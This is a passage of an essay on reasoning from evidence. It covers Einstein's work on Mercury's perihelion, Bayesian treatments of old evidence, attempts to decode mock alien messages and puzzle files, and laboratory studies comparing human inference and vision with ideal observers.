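Janssen's explanation of why the theory succeeded anyway gives Yudkowsky some support. Einstein always kept in mind the practical problem of reconciling the equality of inertial and gravitational mass with special relativity. He relied on a detailed analogy with the electromagnetic field, which is very close to predicting one law from the character of another. When his philosophical aims conflicted with well-supported principles such as the conservation of energy, he was willing to change his approach.

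### Mercury from 1907 to 1915

Mercury's *perihelion*, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In Einstein's day, another 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century remained unexplained.

Einstein had this problem in mind almost from the start. *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, by the Einstein Papers Project, cites a letter of December 1907 in which he hoped that a new theory of gravity would explain the anomaly. In June 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso worked out what the Entwurf theory predicted. Their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds, more than three times the total movement of Mercury's perihelion, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. They had used a value for the Sun's mass that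 was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, their answer was a hundred times the correct figure of 18 arcseconds.

Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, use this calculation to answer the previously hypothetical question of what Einstein would have done if his theory had given the wrong answer for Mercury. It did give the wrong answer, and he kept quiet and went on working on the theory. They think this was perfectly rational. A prediction of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, but one of 18 was only disappointing, because something else might account for the rest. He and Besso had checked whether the Sun's rotation could, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction.

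We can estimate how strong this evidence was by treating the uncertainty of 5 arcseconds as the standard error of a normal distribution. The three theories then compare as follows.

| Theory, with nothing added | Predicted extra movement | Distance from 45 in standard errors | Evidence favoring general relativity over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 9 | 58 bits |
| Entwurf | 18 | 5.4 | 21 bits |
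| General relativity | 43 | 0.4 | – |

On these figures, Mercury favors general relativity over the Entwurf theory by odds of about two million to one, provided nothing is added to the Entwurf theory. If unseen matter near the Sun could add anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds, with every value equally likely, the Entwurf theory plus this matter gives the observed total a reasonable probability, and the evidence against it falls from 21 bits to about three. The same is true of Newton's theory, and astronomers had already proposed a hidden planet, Vulcan, to rescue it. An ideal updater would also assign these theories a lower probability for assuming extra matter, but Einstein's patience with the Entwurf theory in 1913 looks sensible.

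On November 18, 1915, Einstein announced that his new theory gave 43 arcseconds per century for the advance of Mercury's perihelion. Hilbert congratulated him on calculating so fast, and Einstein didn't mention that he had done a similar calculation in 1913. The Einstein Papers Project's *Einstein-Besso on the Mercury Perihelion* describes the two methods as virtually identical. On November 28, Einstein told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that one of his reasons for abandoning the Entwurf theory was that it gave only 18 arcseconds.

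So the history contradicts the claim that Einstein used Mercury only to check his answer. Explaining its orbit was a goal in 1907, the result in 1913 disappointed him, and the orbit gave him a reason to change theories in 1915. But the history supports Yudkowsky's more important point, that Einstein didn't work backward from Mercury's orbit to his equations. He couldn't have identified the final equations from the orbit alone. The equations he had on November 18 were still not quite right, but they give the same 43 arcseconds as the version he corrected a week later, because the two agree in the empty space around the Sun. The likelihood ratio between them was therefore 1, and Einstein had to choose the final version on other grounds.

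### How a known fact can support a new theory

Einstein told a colleague that the result for Mercury had given him heart palpitations. But the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that, according to a simple reading of Bayes' theorem, it should have left him unmoved. If *H* is the theory and *E* is the evidence,

*P*(*H* given *E*) = *P*(*E* given *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*)

Einstein already knew about Mercury's anomaly, so for him *P*(*E*) was 1. *P*(*E* given *H*) was then also 1, so by Bayes' theorem *E* leaves the probability of *H* unchanged. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*.

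One reply is to ask how probable the anomaly would have been for someone who didn't know about it. This gives a sensible likelihood ratio, like those in the table. But it is hard to say what else that person would know. Without the anomaly, Einstein might have abandoned the Entwurf theory later, or never have found general relativity.

Daniel Garber and others replied that Einstein did learn something new in November 1915, because he didn't know what number his theory implied until he did the calculation. Suppose that, if the theory was right, he gave 95% probability, spread evenly, to results between 35 and 55, and that, if it was wrong, he thought any result from 0 to 200 was equally likely. A result of 43 then has a likelihood ratio of about 9.5, or a little over three bits. This explains Einstein's palpitations, but it makes the support depend on one person's state of mind. A student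 who learns the theory and its result for Mercury in the same lecture never makes this discovery, and it seems odd to say that Mercury's orbit gives the student no evidence for the theory.

A third group of Bayesians separates a person's current confidence in a theory from the support that evidence gives it. They measure support from a starting point that includes none of that evidence. Solomonoff induction does this automatically, as Hutter noted. I think this is the best answer for an ideal updater, while Garber's answer describes Einstein better, because Einstein couldn't foresee every consequence of his own theory.

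An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives evidence the same weight whether it arrives before or after the theory, because it can't adjust its theories to fit the evidence. A human theorist can, but general relativity had no number that Einstein could change to fit Mercury's orbit.

The 1919 eclipse tested general relativity's prediction that starlight at the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as Newton's theory or the Entwurf theory predicts. A measurement with a standard error of 0.3 arcseconds should give, on average, about six bits in favor of the correct value. That is much less than the 21 bits that Mercury's orbit gives against the Entwurf theory alone, but more than the three bits that are left if unseen matter could explain the orbit. The eclipse also tested an effect that Vulcan couldn't explain. Yudkowsky says that the measurement wasn't precise enough and favored Einstein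 essentially by luck, but he doesn't cite any analysis of the photographs.

Einstein came to think that neither test was essential. Some readers of *Einstein's Arrogance* doubted that he made the remark about the good Lord, or thought he was joking. But Janssen and Renn quote a 1952 letter to the physicist Max Born in which he says something similar in earnest. He wrote that the equations would be convincing even without the bending of light, Mercury's orbit or the predicted effect of gravity on the color of light. He thought so because the equations avoid Newton's fixed background, which affects everything but is not affected by anything.

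### Could data compression have led to relativity?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the same history to argue that today's language models couldn't have invented general relativity. One influential theory holds that scientists discover laws by looking for shorter descriptions of their data. Zahavy answers that Newton's theory fitted the observations so well that there was almost nothing left to compress, and that reducing prediction errors would not have led a program to a new theory of space and time. Mercury's orbit didn't fit, but a hidden planet could have explained it.

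The figures for Mercury partly support him. The anomaly provides 58 bits of evidence against Newton's theory with nothing added, so there was some error to reduce. But a correction that adds about 45 arcseconds to Mercury's movement needs only four or five bits for the number, plus a short instruction to apply it. General relativity would probably take far more bits to specify, so a reasoner that cared only about compressing planetary data would probably have added the correction to Newton's theory instead.

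Zahavy's argument applies mainly to bounded reasoners that change a theory gradually when it makes errors. An ideal updater with Solomonoff's prior favors the theory that gives the shortest description of everything observed, including light and electricity, so it doesn't need an error to make it search for a new theory.

An obvious reply is that Einstein was reconciling Newton's theory of gravity with Maxwell's equations for electricity, magnetism and light. Each theory fitted its own data, but they disagreed about whether influences can travel instantly. Zahavy concedes that this conflict motivated Einstein, and thinks a modern AI could find it by searching the scientific literature for contradictions. But he argues that finding an error is different from knowing how to fix it. In his view, a language model could plausibly derive the equations if it were given Einstein's physical assumptions,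 but it couldn't come up with those assumptions itself.

Norton's account of what happened in 1907 supports Zahavy here. Physicists knew from the conflict with Maxwell's theory that Newton's theory needed changing, but many changes were acceptable, and most physicists would have been content with a small one. Einstein differed in insisting that all bodies fall exactly alike. Zahavy explains this insistence by appealing to bodily experience. Einstein imagined what a falling person would feel, and Zahavy thinks that a language model can't do this because it has only text. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

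This step is much weaker. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports two published objections. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived the same equations largely by deduction, from special relativity and a particle that carries gravity. That derivation also needs quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1907, so it shows that bodily experience isn't necessary but not that Einstein could have done without it. Farmer suggests that Einstein may only have needed to recognize that two quantities were the same, which a diagram can sometimes reveal. Balani and Panda add the example of Max Planck, who was struggling with a mathematical problem, not imagining a physical sensation, when he proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units.

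Another objection is that Poincaré and Minkowski also had bodies, and presumably knew what falling felt like, yet they were satisfied with the small repair. Bodily experience may have helped Einstein, but it can't explain why he saw what they missed. The history also can't show whether a reasoner without a body would have missed it, because every physicist who worked on the problem had one. A more direct test would be to train a language model only on text from before relativity and see which theory of gravity it produces.

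## Messages people have tried to decode

People can try something close to the alien transmission in Yudkowsky's story, though they can't rerun Einstein's discovery with a different physicist. One person hides a picture or a rule in a string of bits, and others try to recover it. The sender knows the answer, so it is usually clear whether the solvers have found it.

### Two prime numbers and a picture

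In the early 1960s the astronomer Frank Drake composed a trial message of 551 characters, written as if it came from another solar system. According to *Deciphering Drake's Message*, a thread on a physics forum, he sent it to all eleven scientists who were seriously interested in searching for extraterrestrials. The length is a clue to the layout, because 551 is the product of two primes, 19 and 29, so a rectangle made from the characters must have sides of those lengths.

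The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted a longer message of this kind in November 1974. It has 1,679 bits, again the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so the rows must be either 23 or 73 bits long. With rows of 73 the bits look like scattered dots, and with rows of 23 they form a column of small pictures. One more bit would have made the row length much harder to infer, because 1,680 bits fit into 38 different rectangles.

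When Stevens (2009) posted the bits on his blog as a puzzle, a reader arranged them in rows of 23, noticed what looked like a man in the center, and then found the Arecibo message by searching the web for "1679 bits". So the reader got the picture from the data, but he learned its meaning from what other people had written, which an alien could not consult.

His picture was also a mirror image of the original. He couldn't have detected this from the bits alone, because reversing every row leaves each bit with the same neighbors. Someone who knows how human bodies or numerals normally look might notice the reversal, but someone unfamiliar with them would have to guess.

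Unlike the falling apple, the message comes with a unit of length, the wavelength of its own radio signal, which is 12.6 centimeters. It gives a person's height as 14 of these units, or about 1.76 meters. A receiver would already have measured the wavelength but would still have to guess that it was the unit.

### Two million digits in an afternoon, 65,000 in a year

In 2016 René Heller of the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research posted a mock alien message on Twitter. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as two million binary digits, which he also offered as an audio file. The exact number is 1,902,341, the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757. About ten days after the message appeared, johnboker (2016) published code that divides the digits into seven pages, each 359 digits wide and 757 high.

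One solver, who said he had a lot of practice with binary numbers, wrote in the forum thread *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge* that the decoding took him a few hours and that Heller had confirmed his answer. Heller had also given everyone a way to check their work by announcing that page four would reveal how long the message had traveled, which was 50 years. Heller later reported receiving more than 300 replies within a month, 66 of which correctly answered his six questions about the content. About half of the correct solvers had worked independently, and the rest had help from online discussions.

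The message in *A Sign in Space*, a project led by the artist Daniela de Paulis, was harder to decode. According to Scientific American, the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a spacecraft at Mars, beamed it toward Earth on May 24, 2023, and three observatories picked it up 16 minutes later. Volunteers needed about ten days to extract the message from the radio recordings. It was a grid of 256 × 256 black or white cells, or 65,536 bits, with a few clusters of dots on an empty background.

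Nobody could make sense of the dots for about a year. In June 2024 Ken and Keli Chaffin, an American father and daughter, treated the grid as the starting state of a cellular automaton, which is also one of the two theories in Yudkowsky's story. When they ran it, the dots moved and eventually formed diagrams of five amino acids, the molecules that living things use to build proteins. Why a sender would show five amino acids is still open to interpretation, as de Paulis intended.

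This message is 29 times smaller than Heller's but took far longer to decode. Heller's solvers knew they had the right page width as soon as pictures appeared. The Chaffins had to find the right rule for the automaton and run it for long enough, and until then they had little sign of whether they were getting closer.

### Trying every width

Using prime factors to find the picture's dimensions works only if the receiver gets every bit of the message. If one bit of the Arecibo message is lost, 1,678 remain, and since 1,678 is 2 × 839, the receiver would look for a picture two cells wide. The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues have proposed a method that doesn't depend on the factors of the message's length. It arranges the signal into grids of many different dimensions, estimates the description length of each grid, and keeps the grids with the lowest estimates.

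A small example shows why this should work. The letter T on a grid of 5 × 7 cells becomes a string of 35 bits, which a receiver might fold in either of these ways:

```
5 wide      7 wide

#####       #####..
..#..       #....#.
..#..       ...#...
..#..       .#....#
..#..       ....#..
..#..
..#..
```

In the left grid, 4 of the 30 pairs of vertical neighbors differ. In the right grid, 14 of 28 differ, the number expected from coin tosses. The correct folding brings related cells together, so a short program can describe the picture as a bar and a stem, while the wrong folding scatters the stem into dots.

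The difference remains with some noise. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping in transmission, a pair that matched when sent will differ 18% of the time. On average, the correct folding then has about 8 differing pairs out of 30, and the wrong one still has 14 out of 28.

Zenil's method uses a more general measure than vertical neighbors. It cuts the grid into small blocks and looks up each block in a table, which his group compiled by running huge numbers of small programs and recording how often each pattern came out. Patterns that many programs print are probably simple and receive a low value. The method adds up the values of the different blocks, and a block that appears many times adds only slightly more to the total than one that appears once. In a test on the Arecibo message, the correct width produced the lowest estimate. A sender could then use prime factors only to confirm that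 the receiver had found the right shape.

Trying every width takes little computation. A message of 1,679 bits has 838 possible widths between 2 and half its length, so a solver needs about ten bits of evidence to single out one of them. A picture with hundreds of matching neighboring pixels provides much more than that.

No program can calculate true description lengths, and the method's table covers only small blocks, so the method may miss a regularity that spreads over the whole grid. It would probably have found the width of the grid in *A Sign in Space* but not the rule that makes the dots move. It also doesn't reveal what a picture means, so a receiver who has the right picture might still mistake an alien's body for a spacecraft, or a smudge for either. Finally, the method relies on repetition in the message, which compression removes.

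### Can anyone recover an unknown file format?

All these senders wanted people to decode their messages, or at least gave them a chance to. An online argument in 2022 was about ordinary files, which were not made for strangers to decode. It began when someone who had once believed Yudkowsky's claim about the apple wrote that he now thought it close to nonsense. The argument soon turned to whether a reasoner could even discover that a video file contained pictures.

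One defender of the claim set out terms for a test. Someone would give him a file of over a million bytes that contained no deliberate tricks. A standard compression program had to be able to reduce it to less than half its size, but no known program could reduce it to less than a tenth. He expected that he could write a program that reproduced the file and, together with its data, was smaller than the compressed version. The program would also show how the file was organized. He did not expect to discover everything about where the file came from.

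He cited a competition to compress a large part of Wikipedia as support. One of the leading programs contains a dictionary of more than 40,000 words and rules for handling capital letters, so better compression did go together with more knowledge of English. But the programmers already knew English, so the competition doesn't show that they could have worked out its vocabulary from the file.

A critic argued that there are too many possible formats to try. Suppose each pixel takes 64 bits. Three color channels can share these bits in 1,953 ways, four channels in 39,711 ways and five channels in 595,665 ways. The total across all possible numbers of channels is 2^63, or about nine billion billion. The solver also doesn't know that a pixel takes 64 bits, how wide the picture is, or how many bytes of other information come before it.

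These counts are right, but they assume the solver has to guess everything at once. In an uncompressed picture of 1280 × 720 pixels with three bytes per pixel, each row takes 3,840 bytes. A solver who compares every byte with the byte 3,840 places later will find that they tend to be similar. Extra bytes at the beginning make no difference, since they shift all the rows equally. Comparing bytes three places apart would similarly reveal the size of a pixel. Trying every distance up to half the length of the file takes about 2.9 trillion comparisons, or less than an hour at a billion per second. Because the solver can find the row length and the pixel size separately, the times for the two searches are added rather than multiplied.

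The critic also objected that similarity between neighbors can't identify a unique picture, and gave two proofs. The first is that a picture and its mirror image have the same score, which is correct, as Stevens's reader found. The second is that there are vastly more possible pictures than possible scores, so many pictures must share each score. This is also true but hardly matters here, because the solver is choosing among different foldings of one file, not all possible pictures.

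The objection about meaning, which also came up over the apple video, is stronger. A pressure sensor that recorded a one-byte reading every second for two weeks would produce a file of 1,209,600 bytes. To a solver, the bytes might be single readings from one sensor, alternate readings from two sensors, or 302,400 readings of four bytes each. A solver could often tell these apart from real readings, because the last byte of a four-byte number changes much more erratically than the first. But no analysis of the file would reveal whether the numbers are in kilopascals or pounds per square inch, because both hypotheses predict the same bytes.

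People who reverse-engineer file formats usually have the program that writes the files. They change one setting, save again and see which bytes change, or they photograph a white wall with a camera whose format they don't know. Like Cavendish with his balance, they learn from a comparison they have arranged. Someone with a single file can't make such a comparison, and the critic thought that just receiving more files usually wouldn't help either.

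### What compression and encryption remove

Most pictures and videos on real computers are not simple lists of pixel values. A compression program looks for anything predictable in the data and replaces it with something shorter. The letter T illustrates this. A simple program might store the lengths of the runs of equal bits:

5, 2, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 2

The 5 × 7 grid is no longer visible, though the repeated "1, 4" is still a clue that a pattern repeats every five cells. A second program could shorten this to "5, 2, then 1, 4 five times, then 1, 2", which removes that clue too. Each round of compression removes a regularity that a solver could have noticed. Video formats store mainly the changes from one frame to the next, and formats such as JPEG also discard details that people rarely see.

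Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) explains that a radio link carries few bits, so anyone writing to aliens would like to compress the message and add a code that lets the receiver correct errors. But the result would look like random numbers, and according to the essay, guessing the methods behind it would be nearly impossible.

This is probably right for good compression but too pessimistic for simple error-correcting codes, which add redundancy. Suppose the sender follows every eight bits with a ninth, chosen so that each group contains an even number of ones. A solver who tries groups of nine will find that every group has an even number of ones, and the chance of that happening in 100 random groups is one in 2^100. The code restores some of the detectable patterns that compression removed, but they only help the solver recover the compressed data.

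Encrypted messages are harder to decode than compressed ones. A compression method is the same for every file, so someone who guesses it can confirm the guess when the output looks orderly. Decryption also requires a secret key, and a good cipher is designed so that a nearly correct key is no more useful than any other wrong key. Even the defender agreed that probably no superintelligence could recover a video encrypted with a long key.

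By the end, the two sides were close to agreeing about the kind of message in Yudkowsky's story. The critic came to accept that a sender could write a file that a stranger could decode with very few assumptions. He still denied that this would work for arbitrary files, and he thought the story encouraged people to confuse the two cases. The aliens in *That Alien Message* do send their grids uncompressed, and another participant pointed out that most people who wanted to show pictures to an AI system would do the same.

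### The 2022 contest

Another reader of this argument tested it on real people. He wrote a short program to generate a file, which he posted on the forum LessWrong. He asked participants to imagine that a friend at NASA had sent it to them. They had two weeks and could work together, and they would win if they described exactly how the file was generated, ideally with a program that reproduced it.

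The file was 16,760 bytes long, about a sixtieth of the minimum the defender had set. It also compressed less well than he had asked, with a standard zip program reducing it only to 59% of its size. Such programs shorten repeated strings and give common bytes shorter codes, but they can't detect that one number is the product of two others.

The first clue was again repetition. Every eighth byte was 63, 64, 191 or 192, which suggested units of eight bytes. Many programmers would recognize this as the standard *floating-point* format, in which computers store numbers with fractions. Each number has a sign, a scale and a string of digits, and every eighth byte holds the sign and most of the scale. Read this way, the file contained 2,095 numbers between about −4 and 4.2, starting with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05 and 0.675.

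Participants then looked for relationships among the numbers. They noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one (0.65 is half of 1.3, and 1.05 is half of 2.1) and that others came in pairs with opposite signs, such as −1.15 and 1.15. A participant called harfe combined these clues and found the whole rule. The program keeps a list and works through it from the front, adding new numbers at the end. If either of the next two numbers is larger than 2 in size, it adds half of the first and moves on by one place. Otherwise it takes both numbers, *x* and *y*, and adds three new ones, in a step that *Alien Message Contest Solution* writes as

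(*x*, *y*) → (*xy* + 1, *x* − *y*, *y* − *x*)

The last two always have opposite signs, which explains the pairs. The first four steps go as follows.

| Next two numbers | Step | Numbers added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 2.1 | halve the first | 0.65 |
| 2.1 and −0.5 | halve the first | 1.05 |
| −0.5 and 0.65 | combine both | 0.675, −1.15, 1.15 |
| 1.05 and 0.675 | combine both | 1.70875, 0.375, −0.375 |

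harfe's program has fewer than 500 characters, about 3% of the size of the file, and it reproduces every byte. There are so few programs of that length, compared with the number of possible files, that luck is out of the question. The participants had needed two of their 14 days.

They also found patterns that meant nothing. One noted that 13 and 21, the digits of the first two numbers, are both Fibonacci numbers. Another compared all pairs of numbers and found that similar ones tended to lie at positions whose ratio was close to 2/*e*, or 0.736, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. The numbers were similar because each one resembles the earlier ones that produced it, but the ratio has nothing to do with *e*. The organizer's program ran for 1,000 steps, in which it read 1,546 numbers and added 2,092, a ratio of 0.739 that depends only on how often the program happened to halve a number.

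The organizer had expected the distance between a number and its "parents" to make the puzzle tricky. By position 2,000, the parents are more than 500 places back. But at the start of the file they are only two to four places back, so people could find the rule there and check it on the rest.

He counted the result as a point in favor of intelligence but thought the contest had been too easy. He regretted using a standard number format, which he had chosen so that everyone's computer would round numbers the same way. The format may have helped people less than it seems, because the story about aliens led some of them to reject it at first. The critic from the earlier argument was also disappointed by the choice, because he had explicitly excluded such simple formats from his claim.

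The organizer's other reservation, which matters more for the comparison with physics, was that the file contained every number the program had ever produced. A camera, by contrast, records only a tiny part of what happens in front of it, and nobody sees the positions of all the atoms in an apple. If he had published only every tenth number, most of the parents would have been missing, and solvers could not have checked the rule one step at a time.

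### When the search takes too long

The organizer then made a harder puzzle, *Challenge*, which asks for a short program that generates another file and gives several hints. The original program is about as long and complicated as the solution to the first contest. It uses only whole-number arithmetic, logic, loops and lists, and the organizer listed all its numerical constants. He still wrote that he would be shocked if anyone solved it. He partly wanted to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs.

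Nobody had posted a solution under the challenge by May 2024, almost two years later, and it is unclear whether any person or AI system has solved it since. The lack of a posted solution is only weak evidence that the puzzle is too hard for people. One reader thought that many people had used up their effort and interest on the first contest, and the organizer asked whether he should post the second again in August. The lack of a solution by May 2024 also doesn't show what AI systems could do now, because they have become much better at writing programs since then.

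The puzzle shows what affects how hard a short rule is to find. In the first contest, each number depended on at most two earlier ones. Even at position 2,000, there are only about two million pairs of earlier numbers. Trying a thousand simple formulas on each pair would take about two billion tests, which a computer can run in seconds or minutes. Each number that a formula explains also suggests to the solver that they are on the right track. The organizer blamed this feature for making the first puzzle too easy.

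The second program takes nearly ten minutes to run. If a solver had to run each candidate in full, a million candidates would take 19 years, or about ten weeks in a programming language 100 times faster. A million is a small number of candidates, since 20 yes-or-no choices can produce that many programs.

A participant in the earlier argument made a similar calculation about pictures. The patient programmer who was to describe a photograph by tracing rays of light would first have to find a *ray tracer*, a program that does this, and the shortest are about 64 bytes long. If every atom in the universe could test one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, together they could test all programs of up to about 44.6 bytes. Reaching 64 bytes would take about 10^47 times as much work.

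The defender replied that nobody would search in this way. A mathematically minded reasoner would instead list perhaps a million ideas about what a two-dimensional grid could represent, such as the view from a point in three-dimensional space, and then improve each one step by step. This is closer to how people solve such problems, and the first contest went much like that. The participant answered that humans thought of ray tracers only because they already knew a lot about light. Both replies seem right. Good ideas can shorten a search enormously, but a reasoner needs a source for them, and it can refine a guess step by step only if the guess already brings some visible improvement.

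The defender himself gave an example where no such improvement is possible. A file of about a million zeros is encrypted with a 20-character passphrase, in which each character is one of 16 digits or letters. A program of a few thousand bytes could reproduce the result, since it needs only the cipher, the passphrase and the instruction to print zeros. An ideal updater would find this case easy because it already knows what every program prints.

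Suppose a real solver knows which cipher was used and that the original file consists of zeros. There are 2^80 possible passphrases. The first 16 bytes of the encrypted file are enough to identify the right one, because the chance that even one wrong passphrase would also produce them is about one in 280 trillion. But trying every passphrase would take about 38,000 years at a trillion attempts per second. The other million bytes don't shorten the search. Finding a passphrase with 19 correct characters doesn't either, since its output looks as random as that of any other wrong passphrase.

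## People measured against an ideal updater in the laboratory

Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured how much of the evidence people use, which a decoding contest doesn't show. They use problems small enough that they can calculate the ideal updater's answer exactly. People use about a third of the evidence in some tasks and less than a tenth in others, and in a few they respond as if the evidence were stronger than it is.

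### Two bags of poker chips

An experimenter has two bags of poker chips. In one bag 70% of the chips are red and 30% are blue, and in the other the proportions are reversed. She picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that she picked the mostly red bag?

Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, so the four blues cancel four of the reds. The remaining four reds multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The correct answer is 97%, and the draws provide 4.9 bits of evidence.

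Typical answers lie between 70% and 80%. Someone who says 75% gives odds of 3 to 1, which would be correct if the draws had provided only 1.6 bits of evidence. An ideal updater would reach 70% after a single red chip, so this person has moved only slightly further after 12 draws.

Psychologists call this *conservatism*. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a review first published in 1968, Edwards (2013) estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as an ideal updater would after one. The answers about the chips fit this estimate, since people who answered 70% to 80% used between a quarter and two fifths of the evidence.

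Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, varied the starting odds, the number of chips drawn and the strength of the evidence from each chip. Neither the starting odds nor the number of chips affected how conservative people were, but people were less conservative when each chip provided less evidence. They also learned more when their payment depended on their answers. Edwards thought people were conservative mainly because they understand what one chip means but are bad at combining the evidence from many. Another possibility is that they dislike giving extreme numbers.

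Someone who says 75% will still bet on the more likely bag, so conservatism does no harm in a simple choice between the bags. It does harm when the decision depends on the degree of confidence. A bet that wins $1 if the bag is mostly red and loses $5 if it isn't is worth about 80 cents on average, but a person who believes the 75% will turn it down.

### Ignoring the starting odds

In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described what looked like the opposite error. In one experiment, they told some students that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The students estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer.

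Whatever a sketch suggests, the odds should be 49/9, or about 5.4, times higher in the first group than in the second. The average answers were 55% and 50%, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. The proportions should have shifted the odds by 2.4 bits but shifted them by only 0.3. But the students used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch to read. Giving the proportions too little weight is called *base-rate neglect*, where the base rate is how common something is before you consider the evidence about a particular case.

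The economist David Grether proposed a formula in 1980 that allows for both errors:

log-odds after the evidence = *α* × weight of the evidence + *β* × log-odds before the evidence

For an ideal updater, *α* and *β* are both 1. The person who said 75% about the chips had an *α* of about 0.32, and the students had a *β* of about 0.12.

Conservatism and base-rate neglect can occur together, even in the same answer. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a taxi hits someone at night and drives away in a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness, who identifies the color correctly 80% of the time, says the taxi was blue. The base rate provides 2.5 bits of evidence against blue and the witness's report provides 2 bits in favor, so the probability that the taxi was blue is 41%. Many people answer 80%, which ignores the base rate. Someone with the *α* and *β* above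 would answer 56%. This person uses less than a third of the witness's evidence and an even smaller share of the base rate. The answer is therefore too high, which makes the person appear to trust the witness too much.

### Small samples and large ones

People sometimes treat evidence as stronger than it is. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Tversky asked people how likely it was that a coin biased 60 to 40 favored heads rather than tails. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 spins are equally strong evidence, because heads outnumber tails by three in both cases. The correct answer is 77% each time, but the typical answer was 85% after three spins and only about 60% after 17.

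| Observation | Bits available | Bits used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 red chips and 4 blue | 4.9 | 1.6 | 32% |
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 1.8 | 2.5 | 143% |
| 10 heads in 17 spins | 1.8 | 0.6 | 33% |

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge by resemblance. Three heads in three flips looks like what a coin that favors heads would produce, while ten heads in 17 looks nearly even. People attend to the proportion of heads, but with these coins only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters, and it is three in both cases.

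The economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed decades of such experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2019). He found that people usually draw too weak a conclusion, and that the shortfall grows as the sample gets larger and as each observation gets more informative. Phillips and Edwards had seen no effect of the number of draws, and the two results may differ because of whether people see the draws one at a time or all together. Benjamin found that people draw too strong a conclusion mainly from small samples of weak evidence, like the three spins. He also found that people give base rates too little weight but don't usually ignore them.

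A conservative reasoner therefore differs from an ideal updater in more than the amount of data needed. Collecting three times as many observations would make up for the shortfall if it were always the same. But if the shortfall grows with the sample, extra observations help less, and someone who attends to the proportion of heads may never become as confident as the evidence warrants.

### Recognizing shapes in noise

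Nobody consciously calculates probabilities when looking at an object, so vision provides a different kind of test. An experimenter adds random speckles to a picture and turns up the contrast until a person can identify the object, say, three times out of four. A program then does the same task using Bayes' theorem. Vision scientists call this program an *ideal observer*, and they compare it with the person as follows:

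efficiency = signal energy the ideal observer needs ÷ signal energy the person needs

Signal energy is proportional to the square of the contrast. For a known pattern in random noise, the expected evidence is proportional to the signal energy, so a person with an efficiency of 25% does as well as an ideal observer that receives a quarter of the evidence.

People do best with simple patterns. Arthur Burgess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1981 that people reached efficiencies of around 50% when detecting simple patterns in noise or judging their strength. The participants already knew what the pattern looked like and where it would appear.

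Efficiency is much lower for solid objects. In 1995 Bosco Tjan and colleagues showed people speckled pictures of a wedge, a cone, a cylinder or a pyramid, each from one of eight viewpoints, and asked which of the four objects it was. Their ideal observer stored all 32 images. It calculated how probable the speckled picture was under each image, added the probabilities for each object's eight views, and chose the object with the highest total. People's efficiency was between 3% and 8%, so they needed 12 to 33 times as much signal energy as the ideal observer, or about 3.5 to 6 times as much contrast. Tjan and colleagues traced much of the loss to the size of the images, people's uncertainty about where the object was, and their difficulty in detecting it.

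Reading shows how such a loss can arise. In 2003, Denis Pelli and colleagues found that people's efficiency is inversely proportional to word length, so it is about a fifth as high for a five-letter word as for a single letter. An ideal observer combines faint evidence from the whole word, so it can recognize the word even if no single letter is clear. People seem to need to make out each letter separately. If they can't make out a letter, they lose most of the evidence it provides, like a gambler who ignores every throw that gives only weak evidence about whether a die is loaded.

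Long practice doesn't remove this limit. Pelli's group reported in 2006 that after about 3,000 trials, adults could identify the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet as efficiently as fluent readers with years of practice. In every script they tested, efficiency was lower for letters with more complicated shapes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. The ideal observer is given the exact images and the statistics of the speckles. Human vision has to cope with shadows, movement and unfamiliar objects, and a person can't turn off the processing this requires just because an experiment contains only four shapes. Some of the 92% to 97% loss may occur because human vision is prepared for other tasks.

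### Guessing a total from one number

People come much closer to the ideal in some everyday predictions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had earned $10 million so far, or how long an 18-year-old man would live. Each student made one guess about each of five topics.

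The ideal answer combines a prior with the assumption that the student is equally likely to encounter the film or the man at any point in its run or his life. Under that assumption, the probability of observing a particular value *t* is 1 divided by the total. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the prior from real records, including 5,302 films and 2,150 members of the US House of Representatives. The best guess is the median of the posterior distribution, and its form depends on the prior.

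| Subject | Shape of the prior | Ideal guess |
|---|---|---|
| Life spans, film running times | bell curve | near the average at first, then slightly above *t* |
| Film takings, poem lengths | power law (many small totals, a few enormous ones) | *t* times a constant |
| Terms in Congress, pharaohs' reigns | a peak with a long tail | *t* plus a constant |

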